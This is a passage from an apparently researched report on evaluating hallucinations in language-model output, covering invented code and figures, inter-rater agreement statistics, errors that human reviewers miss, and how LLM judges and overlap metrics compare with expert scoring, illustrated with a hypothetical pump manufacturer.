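Claude's cost estimate for one vehicle was more than 600 times the experts' figure. It was also more than ten times the $25 million that Claude gave in another answer for buying and running the whole fleet. Both figures were in the right format, with a budget year and a short justification. An engineer who read only one of the answers would miss the contradiction, so one reviewer should read all of a model's answers on the same subject together.

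The description given to Claude contained no costs, so even the experts' figure of $0.6 million would have been unsupported if Claude had written it. A reviewer checking only for truth would have accepted that lucky guess. Topcu and colleagues would have preferred the model to explain that it couldn't do the calculation, or at least to warn that the number might be wrong.

Overspecification adds goals that sound desirable but nobody asked for. Engineers can test how many mines a vehicle detects, but not whether it prevents all losses from disease and natural disasters. A design team could spend money on the second goal without ever being able to show that the vehicle met it.

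The hand comparison has limits. The coders knew a model had written the passages, and they compared them with the work of only one expert team, although another team might have written something different. The researchers themselves thought Claude's reading of "environmental" fitted the Defense Department's usual definition. They examined only one model's passages by hand, so the study can't show which of the three models speculated least.

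### Invented functions, packages and reasons

Speculation about a vehicle's cost can survive until somebody checks the figure, but invented code often fails as soon as somebody runs it. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed 60 papers and define code hallucination as plausible output that relies on elements that are invented, nonexistent or unsupported by the context. These include functions and packages (ready-made code that programs can use), as well as parameters, the settings that a function accepts. Software can catch some of them:

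| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent package | A program imports a package that nobody has published | Look it up in the package registry and try to install it |
| Nonexistent function | "np.linear_regression", which the NumPy library doesn't have | Run the code or use a program that checks function names |
| Nonexistent parameter | The "delay" setting in the pressure function's documentation | Compare the documentation with the function's definition |
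| Wrong version | "torch.compile" in a version of PyTorch older than 2.0 | Run the code on the company's own setup |
| Ignored request | One sorting method when the user asked for another | Have a reviewer compare the code with the request |
| Invented reason | "The author wanted to ignore spikes" | Ask the author or search the project's records |

Even the first four checks can miss faults. A package may exist and still be the wrong one. In Python, a call to a nonexistent function causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so a fault in rarely used code can go unnoticed for months. Both sorting methods put the list in the right order, so either would pass an ordinary test, even if the one the model chose is far too slow for the job. Documentation is harder to check because nobody runs it, and a technician may be the first to discover that the "delay" setting doesn't exist.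 A programmer can find such errors earlier by writing a script that checks whether every function and parameter name in the documentation appears in the code.

Gao and colleagues warn that models are more likely to hallucinate about private code, because they have seen little or none of it in training. Public registries don't help there either, so the pump company would have to check names against its own code. An outside reviewer might not know that an internal function with an official-sounding name doesn't exist.

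The review also distinguishes hallucinations from ordinary mistakes, defining hallucinations as errors that arise when a model guesses with too much confidence. This distinction may help researchers who want to fix the cause, but reviewers see only the output. An engineer can't tell whether a model wrote "delay" because it guessed or because it confused two functions, so the company's rubric should have engineers check whether the setting exists without judging the cause of the error.

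Tools can also check some explanations of code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) proposes translating a model's written reasoning into formal statements, which verification software can then test. An LLM judge could check the reasoning instead, but it may hallucinate too. Formal checking suits a claim such as "this value can never be negative", because its truth depends on the code. It can't confirm why the programmer chose the middle reading, because the code would work the same way if the programmer had copied it from a textbook.

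### Judging the reasons for a decision

Reasons matter most for decisions about a program's architecture, because those decisions are hard to reverse. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 such decisions from public programming forums, along with the reasons people had given for them. They gave five models each problem and decision, and asked for the reasons. They chose models that were already old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, because they wanted discussions that the models couldn't have seen in training.

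They sorted every argument into one of four groups. An insightful argument matched one that people had given in the original discussion. A helpful one was correct and relevant, but nobody had mentioned it. An uncertain one was too vague, or lacked the context needed to judge it, and a misleading one was wrong. The table gives the average number of arguments per model for all 100 decisions, under three ways of prompting:

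| Arguments | Simple request | Step-by-step analysis | Five cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 124.2 | 135.4 | 141.6 |
| Helpful | 294.6 | 401.6 | 359.6 |
| Uncertain | 22.0 | 26.2 | 21.8 |
| Misleading | 14.2 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Total | 455.0 | 576.6 | 531.4 |

With the simple request, only about 27% of the arguments matched the original discussion. If the researchers had counted everything else as hallucination, the rate would have been about 73%, yet they judged only about 3% of the arguments to be misleading. They considered about nine in ten of the arguments nobody had raised helpful. People gave about two arguments per decision, so their lists were probably incomplete, and an argument missing from them wasn't necessarily bad.

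Percentages can also hide extra work for the reader. Step-by-step analysis lowered the share of uncertain arguments from 4.9% to 4.6% but raised their number from 22 to about 26, because the models wrote more.

An argument could be "helpful" without being the real reason for the decision. In one discussion, a project chose the Debian operating system partly because developers had lost time switching from other systems. A model without information about that history could still correctly describe Debian's other advantages. Its arguments might help a team facing a similar choice, but they would mislead someone studying the project's history. The researchers sorted the arguments themselves instead of asking outside architects or the people who had made the decisions, so the counts reflect what one research team found convincing.

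da Silva and Gama did ask outside experts. Four senior architects read the five meeting transcripts and listed 23 decisions, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of them. For two of the meetings, though, the system had recorded decisions that the transcripts supported and the architects had left out. An expert's list can therefore be a poor test of support, and reviewers should go back to the transcript before calling a decision invented.

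The students who had taken part in the meetings were more positive than the architects' comparison might suggest. They agreed with the recorded decision in 52 of 55 ratings and found the record clear and complete in 51. They knew their own projects, but a rating of a whole record doesn't show whether they noticed each invented number. The architects' comparison revealed another invented number, a claim of "93% industry adoption" that was in none of the transcripts.

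### When a guess is useful

Experts may object that a model that never goes beyond its sources would be of little use to them. An engineer who asks why a pump vibrates wants possible causes, and the manual may not list the right one. A programmer who inherits code from someone who has left the company may prefer a good guess about its purpose to no explanation. Zhou and colleagues thought that even the arguments they called uncertain might prompt an architect to check something worthwhile. Topcu and colleagues found some of Claude's additions useful, such as a list of ships, aircraft and trucks that could carry the vehicle, although the document didn't need that much detail.

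This is a good reason to let models speculate, but readers must be able to tell which parts are speculation. da Silva and Gama consider added background useful but provisional, and want people to be able to trace its source. For the pressure function, the model could describe what the code does in one paragraph and give possible reasons in another, under a heading such as "Not confirmed by the author". A general warning at the bottom of the page is much less useful because it applies to every sentence. Mik expects most users to ignore the one ChatGPT displays.

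Like terminology, guesses need a separate score, so that good ideas about vibration can't make up for an invented torque figure. Engineers can first count the unsupported statements that the model presents as fact, then rate its labelled guesses for usefulness on another scale. Deducting a point for every unsupported statement, labelled or not, would favour models that write as little as possible. Norman and colleagues already make part of this distinction by defining hallucination to cover only unqualified statements.

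Some guesses are unacceptable even when labeled as guesses. "The torque is probably 80 Nm" is properly hedged, but a technician may use the number anyway. For figures that could damage a pump or injure someone, the company could forbid guesses and give credit for a response that says the manual has no answer. For a question about vibration, it could ask for several possible causes, each with a test that would rule it out.

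## How far reviewers agree, and which errors they miss

Suppose two of the pump company's engineers separately read the same 100 answers, flag any answer they think presents an unsupported statement as fact, and give the same verdict on 90. If they flagged only a few answers, this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because they would have agreed on most answers even if they had flagged at random. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how many unsupported statements both engineers missed.

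### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the engineers' agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the engineers agree, and p_e, the chance agreement, is the share on which they would agree if each flagged the same number of answers as before but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

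Suppose both engineers flag 5 answers and both clear 85, while each flags another 5 that the other clears. Each has then flagged 10% of the answers. By chance, both would flag 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% and both would clear 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so p_e is 0.82:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Now suppose both flag 45 and both clear 45, and each again flags 5 that the other clears. Each has flagged half the answers, so p_e is 0.50:

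κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The engineers agree on 90 answers in both cases, but the lower kappa reflects a real difference. When they have 5 flagged answers in common, each engineer flags only 50% of the answers the other flags. When they have 45 in common, each flags 90%.

Kappa can fall when a model makes fewer errors, though, even if the reviewers are just as skilled. Suppose each engineer catches 60% of the answers with unsupported statements and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If 40% of a model's answers contain unsupported statements, two engineers will agree on about 75% of answers, with a kappa of 0.37. If a better model has such statements in only 5% of its answers, they will agree on about 89%, but kappa will fall to 0.20. This happens because wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when fewer answers contain unsupported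 statements, and two engineers seldom wrongly flag the same answer. A company therefore shouldn't compare kappas from studies with very different error rates.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between reviewers, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of reviewers, even if some of them haven't scored every answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also treat scores of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. For two reviewers and a yes-or-no question, it gives nearly the same result as kappa, so it is also lower when errors are rare.

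Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, p_e is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that reviewers flag. This is small when flags are rare, so AC1 stays high:

| How two engineers judge 100 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag 45, both clear 45, each flags 5 others | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
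| Both flag 5, both clear 85, each flags 5 others | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| One flags 10, the other flags none | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

AC1 can hide a serious problem, because the pair in the last row could have reached 0.89 even if one engineer had cleared every answer without reading it. The company should report how many answers both engineers flagged, how many each flagged alone and how many both cleared, since anyone can calculate all these statistics from those four counts.

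### From 0.98 to 0.21

Reviewers can agree almost perfectly about hallucinations if they know the right answers. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif et al., 2026) describes a competition for software that detects hallucinations in Arabic. For one of its datasets, two annotators labelled 14,059 answers that 17 models had given to 827 questions. The annotators had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question. Their rule for doubtful cases was to label an invented claim stated as fact a hallucination, and a wrong answer that admitted uncertainty only an error. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model.

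One model was asked when the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University and answered "In the year 1945". The year is right, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus. A reviewer who only looked up the year would probably have passed the answer, while the annotators could see from the verified answer that the question named the wrong university. The dataset's makers also chose questions that regularly cause hallucinations, so the rarity of hallucinations is unlikely to have lowered kappa much.

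Reviewers agree less as the categories get finer. In a second dataset of 4,000 answers, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 for the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 for its detailed type. The pump company's reviewers will probably agree more on whether a statement is unsupported than on whether it is an embellishment or an invented reason.

Experts agreed much less in *TrainShield* (Pizzenti, Tipaldo and colleagues, 2026). TrainShield is a browser extension that shows people a quiz and a short lesson when they do something risky, such as typing a credit card number into a chatbot. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each wrote the quiz and lesson for ten situations. Six security experts rated the 40 outputs from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy and difficulty, with three experts rating each output. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.34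 and 0.47, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggested as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Pizzenti and colleagues expected the low agreement, because the experts were judging teaching quality as well as correctness. That explains disagreement about difficulty better than disagreement about accuracy. But their accuracy score also combined technical correctness with relevance to the situation. One expert could give a correct question about the wrong threat a 1 because it was irrelevant, while another might score it higher because it was correct. The low alpha matters mostly for close results. The experts could disagree about individual quizzes and still be right that a small Llama model did far worse than the others, but Claude's narrow lead over Gemini is much less certain.

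Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *CHATREPORT* (Ni, Bingler and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to answer questions about companies' sustainability reports. Two annotators checked whether the reports fully supported each of 110 answers per model. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.54 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.21 for GPT-4's.

The annotators' final labels put hallucinations in about 31% of GPT-4's answers and only 16% of ChatGPT's, so rarity can't explain the lower agreement on GPT-4's answers. If each annotator flagged roughly those shares, the two disagreed on about a third of GPT-4's answers and an eighth of ChatGPT's. Ni and colleagues blame GPT-4's tendency to summarize and paraphrase, which makes it harder to match a claim to a sentence in the report. But by their own measure, GPT-4 reused more of the reports' wording than ChatGPT did. The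 difficulty may therefore have come from the conclusions GPT-4 added, since reviewers who find the right passage can still disagree about whether a conclusion follows from it.

### Two meanings of "coherence"

Reviewers can also disagree because they are answering different questions. *Comparing Two Model Designs for Clinical Note Generation* (Brake and Schaaf, 2024) tested two ways of turning a recorded medical appointment into a note. In one design, a single model wrote the whole note. In the other, three models each wrote one section without seeing the rest. Five reviewers, three of them medical experts, read 80 notes and judged whether each was coherent and whether it gave the patient's age, gender and injured body part consistently.

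Two of the five medical experts took "coherent" to mean that the treatment plan had to address every problem in the patient's history, and they preferred the separate models. The other three only looked for contradictions between sections, and they preferred the single model. Across all five reviewers, the share of notes rated coherent was almost equal, at 68.0% for the single model and 68.5% for the separate ones. A manager who saw only those averages would have missed that each design was better by a different definition of coherence.

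The five reviewers' kappa for coherence was 0.18 (Fleiss's kappa, which allows more than two reviewers). For two medical experts who interpreted the word similarly, it was 0.45. Brake and Schaaf also gave the task to a language model, which they told to answer "FALSE" if the plan left out a condition from the history. Giving the reviewers the same instruction might have prevented their disagreement. At the pump company, "complete" could cause similar trouble, because one engineer may expect every step in the manual and another only the steps the technician asked about.

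The reviewers made mistakes even when they all understood the criterion. When they disagreed about whether a patient's age or gender stayed the same throughout a note, the majority was always right. Some disagreements about body parts were harder to settle, such as whether "left foot pain" and "left big toe pain" are consistent.

The paper's percentages for agreement between reviewers are wrong. Each one equals the average share of notes that the reviewers marked as satisfactory. A calculation from kappa gives about 85% agreement between the two reviewers without medical training when they judged body parts. Their kappa was only 0.25 because, again, flags were rare, with only about one note in nine marked as inconsistent.

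### Errors that reviewers overlook

If two engineers check a model's answer against a manual printed before last year's bulletin changed a torque figure, both will accept the outdated figure, and kappa will count this as agreement. Measuring how many errors reviewers miss requires answers whose errors are already known.

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024) analysed the errors in ChatGPT's answers in detail, then tested what programmers noticed. The researchers gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the error rates are out of date. The researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted human answers and other sources such as official documentation, and found errors in 52% of the answers. The most common errors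 were conceptual, such as explaining the benefits of a programming technique to someone who had asked how to use it. False statements, faulty code and misused terms were less common.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged answers to some of these questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly. For each question, participants saw ChatGPT's answer and a human's in the same format and in random order. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average.

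The participants failed to recognize 39% of the incorrect answers. In interviews, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors, but a study this small could easily have missed such a link. All the participants had tested code from at least one answer, so they weren't relying only on ChatGPT's explanations. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors that took a long time to check, such as those that required reading long documentation.

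The 39% figure is rough because it comes from twelve people and five incorrect answers. It also counts answers rather than individual errors, so an answer could still count as a success if a programmer noticed one mistake and missed two others. But on average, participants correctly rated the human answers as more accurate, giving them 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. Reviewers can miss many errors and still identify the better source if the difference is large enough.

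### Confident answers get an easier ride

Missed errors can reverse a close comparison if reviewers miss a larger share in one model's answers. Suppose model A makes unsupported statements in 20 answers and model B in 15. If reviewers notice half of A's but four fifths of B's, they will count 10 against A and 12 against B, and a company relying on those counts will choose the worse model.

A confident tone can lead reviewers to miss errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* tested this with models from 2023, which wrote texts such as news summaries and how-to guides. The researchers varied the tone by adding instructions to respond, for example, "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers then marked errors without seeing these instructions. To estimate the true number of errors, the researchers checked 300 outputs for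 each type of error themselves.

The crowd workers noticed too few factual errors, especially when the text was assertive. They reported more errors in the cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate. The researchers' own check found fewer errors in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

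The researchers knew what they were testing when they did their own check, and the crowd workers weren't experts. A confident tone, like a model's name, will probably sway engineers less when they review a torque figure than when they review an explanation of why a pump vibrates, which could take an hour to check.

A fault in one quality can also affect scores for unrelated ones. To check that crowd workers were paying attention, the researchers included some texts that answered a different request. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the researchers had told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. At the pump company, an engineer who is annoyed by an answer to the wrong question may also judge its facts too strictly.

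Besides tone, reviewers can be misled by an answer's length, formality and number of citations. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on all three. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), more than half of the ordinary users who had encountered a hallucination said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. People can only report the hallucinations they noticed, so well-written ones are probably missing from their accounts.

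### Evidence beyond the older models

Few studies seem to have tested how many errors experts miss in the newest models' answers. Studies that plant errors are the best substitute, because the researchers know what reviewers should find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and omissions. This result should stay relevant longer than the Stack Overflow study's, since it depends less on how often a particular model makes mistakes. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own.

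*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human reviewers reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors may be easier to notice than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

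A better model's errors may be harder for an engineer to catch. After thirty correct answers in a row, the engineer may check the next one less carefully. The errors may also be subtler than an older model's, as the disagreement over GPT-4's sustainability answers suggests.

### Helping reviewers find more

Reviewers benefit from the right sources only if they can find the relevant passage quickly. The annotators in the Arabic study had a verified answer next to each question, while the programmers in the Stack Overflow study could search the whole web and still missed many errors. The pump company should therefore give its engineers both the manual and the expected answer, with a page number.

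Time probably matters too. Kabir and colleagues spent about 216 hours labelling 517 answers, or 25 minutes per answer, including time spent agreeing on their categories. Their participants had about two minutes per answer. The researchers also labelled in more detail, so it's unclear how many more errors the participants would have found with extra time. At 25 minutes each, the 90 answers assigned to one pump engineer would take almost 38 hours. The company could reserve such long reviews for questions where a mistake could injure someone.

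Engineers can use their time better by checking claims one at a time than by forming an overall impression. A checklist helped the scientists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* find more false citations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although its reviewers were language models rather than people. The researchers made 131 versions of 47 complete clinical notes, each missing one fact, and asked the models to score every version and its original. The best method that judged the whole note at once scored the incomplete version lower in 53% to 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A method that first listed the facts from the appointment and then looked for each one in the note reached 79%.

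With such a list, an engineer can look for a specific item, such as the leak check, instead of asking whether anything is missing. But when the software judged notes one at a time instead of in pairs, the best version found only a little over a third of the incomplete ones.

The company can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones its engineers miss. Suppose a colleague hides 20 errors in the answers and the engineers find 12, or 60%. If they also find 18 real errors, there are probably about 18 / 0.60 = 30 real errors in total. The estimate is rough, and it assumes the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The colleague should plant some in every model's answers, keeping that model's style, to see whether the engineers are more lenient towards one model. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the answers for work.

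A calibration session, in which reviewers score the same answers separately and then discuss their differences, can greatly improve agreement. When two of the Stack Overflow researchers labelled 20 answers separately, their kappa was 0.45. After they discussed their disagreements, clarified some categories and merged others, their kappa on 20 new answers was 0.83. Using new answers matters because the researchers might have remembered their decisions on the old ones. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer categories. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the labels became more correct, since people can talk each other into the same mistake, as in a focus group. A calibration session should therefore include some answers whose errors the organisers already know.

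How much a second reader helps depends on whether both readers miss the same errors. If two engineers each miss 40% of errors independently, both will miss only 16%, but if they miss the same ones, the total missed stays at 40%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes this point about doctors who use a language model as a second reader. It also mentions a trial in which cognitive forcing, a technique that makes people reconsider their first judgement, did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Telling engineers to think again may not be enough if they lack the knowledge to see the mistake.

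Two engineers with the same training might have a high kappa and miss the same errors. The company may do better to pair a seal specialist with a motor specialist, even if they agree less often. If each specialist finds some planted errors that the other missed, the second reading is probably worth the extra hours.

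## Expert judgement compared with automated metrics

Software could score all 360 of the pump company's answers in minutes, and even an LLM judge, at about a cent per answer, would cost less than four dollars. This would save time and money only if the scores matched what the engineers would have found.

### How a wrong torque earns a high score

Suppose the reference answer is "Tighten the housing bolts to 60 Nm in a cross pattern." One model copies this sentence but gets the torque wrong, and another gives the right instruction in its own words. BLEU calculates what share of an answer's words also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words:

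BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. The factor b lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference and is 1 in this example.

| | "Tighten the housing bolts to 80 Nm in a cross pattern." | "Working crosswise, torque each bolt on the housing to 60 newton metres." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 10 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
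| Two-word sequences | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Three-word sequences | 6 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
| Four-word sequences | 4 of 8 | 0 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0 |

BLEU gives 0.70 to the answer that could crack the housing and 0 to the correct one. Scores are usually less extreme in practice, because most people calculate BLEU over many sentences at once. But the metric still counts the torque as one of eleven words, no more important than "pattern". A short script that compared only the numbers would have caught the error.

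Automated tests check what a program does, so they are much more informative than word overlap. But they miss whatever nobody thought to test. A new function for the middle pressure reading could pass every test and still duplicate one the program already has, and the program's maintainer would probably send it back.

### A technical writer and a GPT-4 judge

de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, compared a professional's scores with both kinds of automated score. They used an internal Nokia chatbot that answers from the documentation of Network as Code, a product for controlling mobile networks from software. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B each answered 12 prompts at two temperatures, which gave 72 responses, some of them whole pages of documentation.

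One technical writer scored each response from 0 to 1, deducting points for errors with an adapted version of DQF-MQM. An LLM judge, itself a GPT-4 model, scored the same responses against the official documentation. The researchers also calculated BLEU, ROUGE and the share of words in common. They then fitted a statistical network, in which the link between two scores normally shows what remains after accounting for all the others:

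| Score | Link with the writer's score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.27 |
| Word overlap (share of the reference's words in the response) | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.13 |
| BLEU | −0.33 |

A link of 1 would be perfect, so even the judge's is weak to moderate. BLEU and the other overlap metrics measure nearly the same thing, and once a network has accounted for the others, the link for the little that is left of BLEU can be negative even if responses with high BLEU scores weren't generally worse. De Souza and colleagues suspect that BLEU's penalty for short texts explains the negative link. They conclude that the writer's scores were closer to the judge's than to the overlap metrics. This is true of the positive links, but the BLEU link is the largest of all if its sign is ignored.

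Both the writer and the judge ranked GPT-4 first. The writer ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo second and Mistral third, while the judge reversed them. A GPT-4 judge might favour GPT-4's answers, but that is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's first place because the writer agreed. Still, a judge ranking the three models at random would pick the same winner as the writer one time in three.

The writer and the judge scored one response very differently. The prompt asked for an example of attaching a device to a network slice, a reserved part of a network. The writer gave GPT-4's code a score of 1.0. The judge gave it 0.25, with the explanation that the response was relevant and correct but didn't mention the need for an active slice. That explanation was reasonable, and the writer had considered the same omission and decided that it didn't matter in reply to a direct question. But the score didn't match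 the explanation, because on the judge's scale 0.25 means major errors and a relevant and correct answer should get 0.75. The judge gave almost every response either 0.25 or 0.75 and never used 0.5, so a company that reads only the scores would miss both the reasonable objection and the scoring error.

The study used only one writer, so it can't show how much of the disagreement came from the judge's errors. A second writer might also have disagreed with the first.

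### An examination with two sets of marks

The gap can be far larger. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgement in a fictional case. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o. In this table, the committee's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second:

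| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik, a small Polish model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgement (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

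The committee scored all three models below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o gave all three passing scores. Their scores were closest on language and furthest apart on the law. Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist, and GPT-4.1's relied on earlier rulings that had little to do with the case. Committee members admitted that the drafts had looked sound to them too at first glance.

GPT-4o's marks were also furthest above the committee's for the worst draft. The difference was 51 points for GPT-4.1, 60 for Claude and 77 for Bielik. Subtracting the average difference from each of GPT-4o's marks would therefore leave the three models almost level, although the committee's marks for the best and the worst were 29 points apart.

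The committee knew that AI had written the drafts, because the rules on exam secrecy made blinding impossible. Its members said this didn't influence them, but it may have lowered the models' marks somewhat. Any such effect can hardly explain the gap between 0 and 28 for legal provisions, since anyone with the statute can check whether an article exists. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might mark more strictly. Even so, the committee's marks were the only reason to doubt the 88.

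### Narrow questions with the evidence at hand

GPT-4o's instructions contained the marking criteria and the correct solution, so a reference answer alone doesn't make a judge reliable. The solution listed points such as the right fee and the provision that sets it, which helps a judge check whether a draft includes them. But when a draft cites another article, the judge has to know the law to tell whether that article exists and applies. GPT-4o also had to give a single score out of 30 for everything about the use of legal provisions.

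In the same study, GPT-4o was given descriptions of 101 appeals and answered narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal, with an average accuracy of 97.7%. Some answers were easy to guess because nearly all the cases were alike, but the model could find the relevant information in the descriptions.

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ClinHallu*, combined narrow questions with reference answers. Their benchmark has 7,031 questions about medical images. Models must describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer. An LLM judge compares each step with a reference and decides whether it contains a hallucination. Two people with medical backgrounds labelled a tenth of the benchmark, which allowed the researchers to compare their agreement with each other (measured by kappa) and their average agreement with the judge:

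| Label | Between the two people | Between a person and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Hallucination in the image description | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination in the medical knowledge | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination in the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The judge agreed with each of the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other. However, another model had written the reference steps, and the judge had then filtered them for format and for consistency with the known final answer. Those checks don't guarantee that a reference describes the image correctly. It could mention a shadow that isn't there and still lead to the correct diagnosis. If the two people worked from the same references, such an error could mislead both them and the judge, and kappa would stay high.

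A judge also doesn't need a reference answer if it has the source. In *HalluJudge*, Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked comments that an AI code reviewer at the software company Atlassian wrote about code changes. They counted a comment as hallucinated if the code change failed to support even one of its claims. For example, a comment might warn of a database attack when the change has nothing to do with databases. Researchers labelled 143 comments by hand and found 32 hallucinated. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 then judged the comments using four prompts.

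The best prompt, which made Gemini 3 argue both for and against each comment before deciding, achieved an F1 score of 0.85. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that are hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated comments that the model flags. Asking only for a verdict scored 0.82 and cost $0.009 per comment. These scores may overstate how well the model finds hallucinations. One of the weaker results has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.67, but the paper's formula gives an F1 of 0.69 for that precision and recall. The scores may therefore be averages over hallucinated and sound comments, and the sound ones, which made up 78% of the total, are easier to get right.

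### When the judge has to notice what is missing

Architecture documents are harder to judge than single comments because the evidence can be anywhere in them or missing. In *Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents*, Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel (2026) studied two programs from an online marketplace for German local authorities. Two software architects rated 25 statements about each program's documentation, such as whether it justified the key design decisions, from 0 (disagree completely) to 4 (agree completely). A tool built on two small, older models, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, rated the same statements three times.

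For the program with extensive documentation, the tool's ratings differed from the architects' average by 27%. For the other, which had only 11 text files, they differed by 43%, and the tool gave no result for three statements. If these are percentages of the four-point range, 43% is about 1.7 points, slightly more than the average difference of 1.6 points between two people picking ratings from 0 to 4 at random. The 27% difference, about 1.1 points, is only slightly better than the result of always answering 2, which would be off by an average of 1.2 points if the architects' ratings were evenly spread.

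The tool was partly at fault because it selected files by keyword and rated each one separately, so it could easily miss answers in one file to questions raised in another. When documentation is sparse, a judge must also decide whether something is absent, which language models had difficulty doing in the clinical notes with missing facts. Elberzhager and colleagues don't report how much the two architects differed, so readers can't tell how much agreement was possible.

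An early version of the marketplace used a language model for almost everything, but the results were hard to reproduce. The final service uses ordinary software for most criteria and a language model only for a few that such software can't assess, such as whether people are rude in a project's discussions.

The pump company could divide the work in a similar way. "Is this answer accurate?" is too broad a question for a judge. A script is enough to check whether the answer gives 60 Nm, and a language model that is given page 41 can reasonably be asked whether the page supports the instruction. An engineer should decide whether a worn bearing is a likely cause of a vibration, because that depends on knowledge that may not be in any document.

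### What developers liked

A judge that agrees with careful annotators may still disagree with users. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also collected 557 comments to which Atlassian developers had reacted with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Among the comments that the judge passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, depending on the model and prompt. That is only slightly higher than the 66% (370) among all 557 comments, though the researchers present it as good alignment with developers' preferences.

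Based on the paper's percentages, a filter using the judge with the prompt that scored best against the annotators would have blocked about 198 comments. Developers had liked roughly 65% of those, which is about a third of all the comments they liked.

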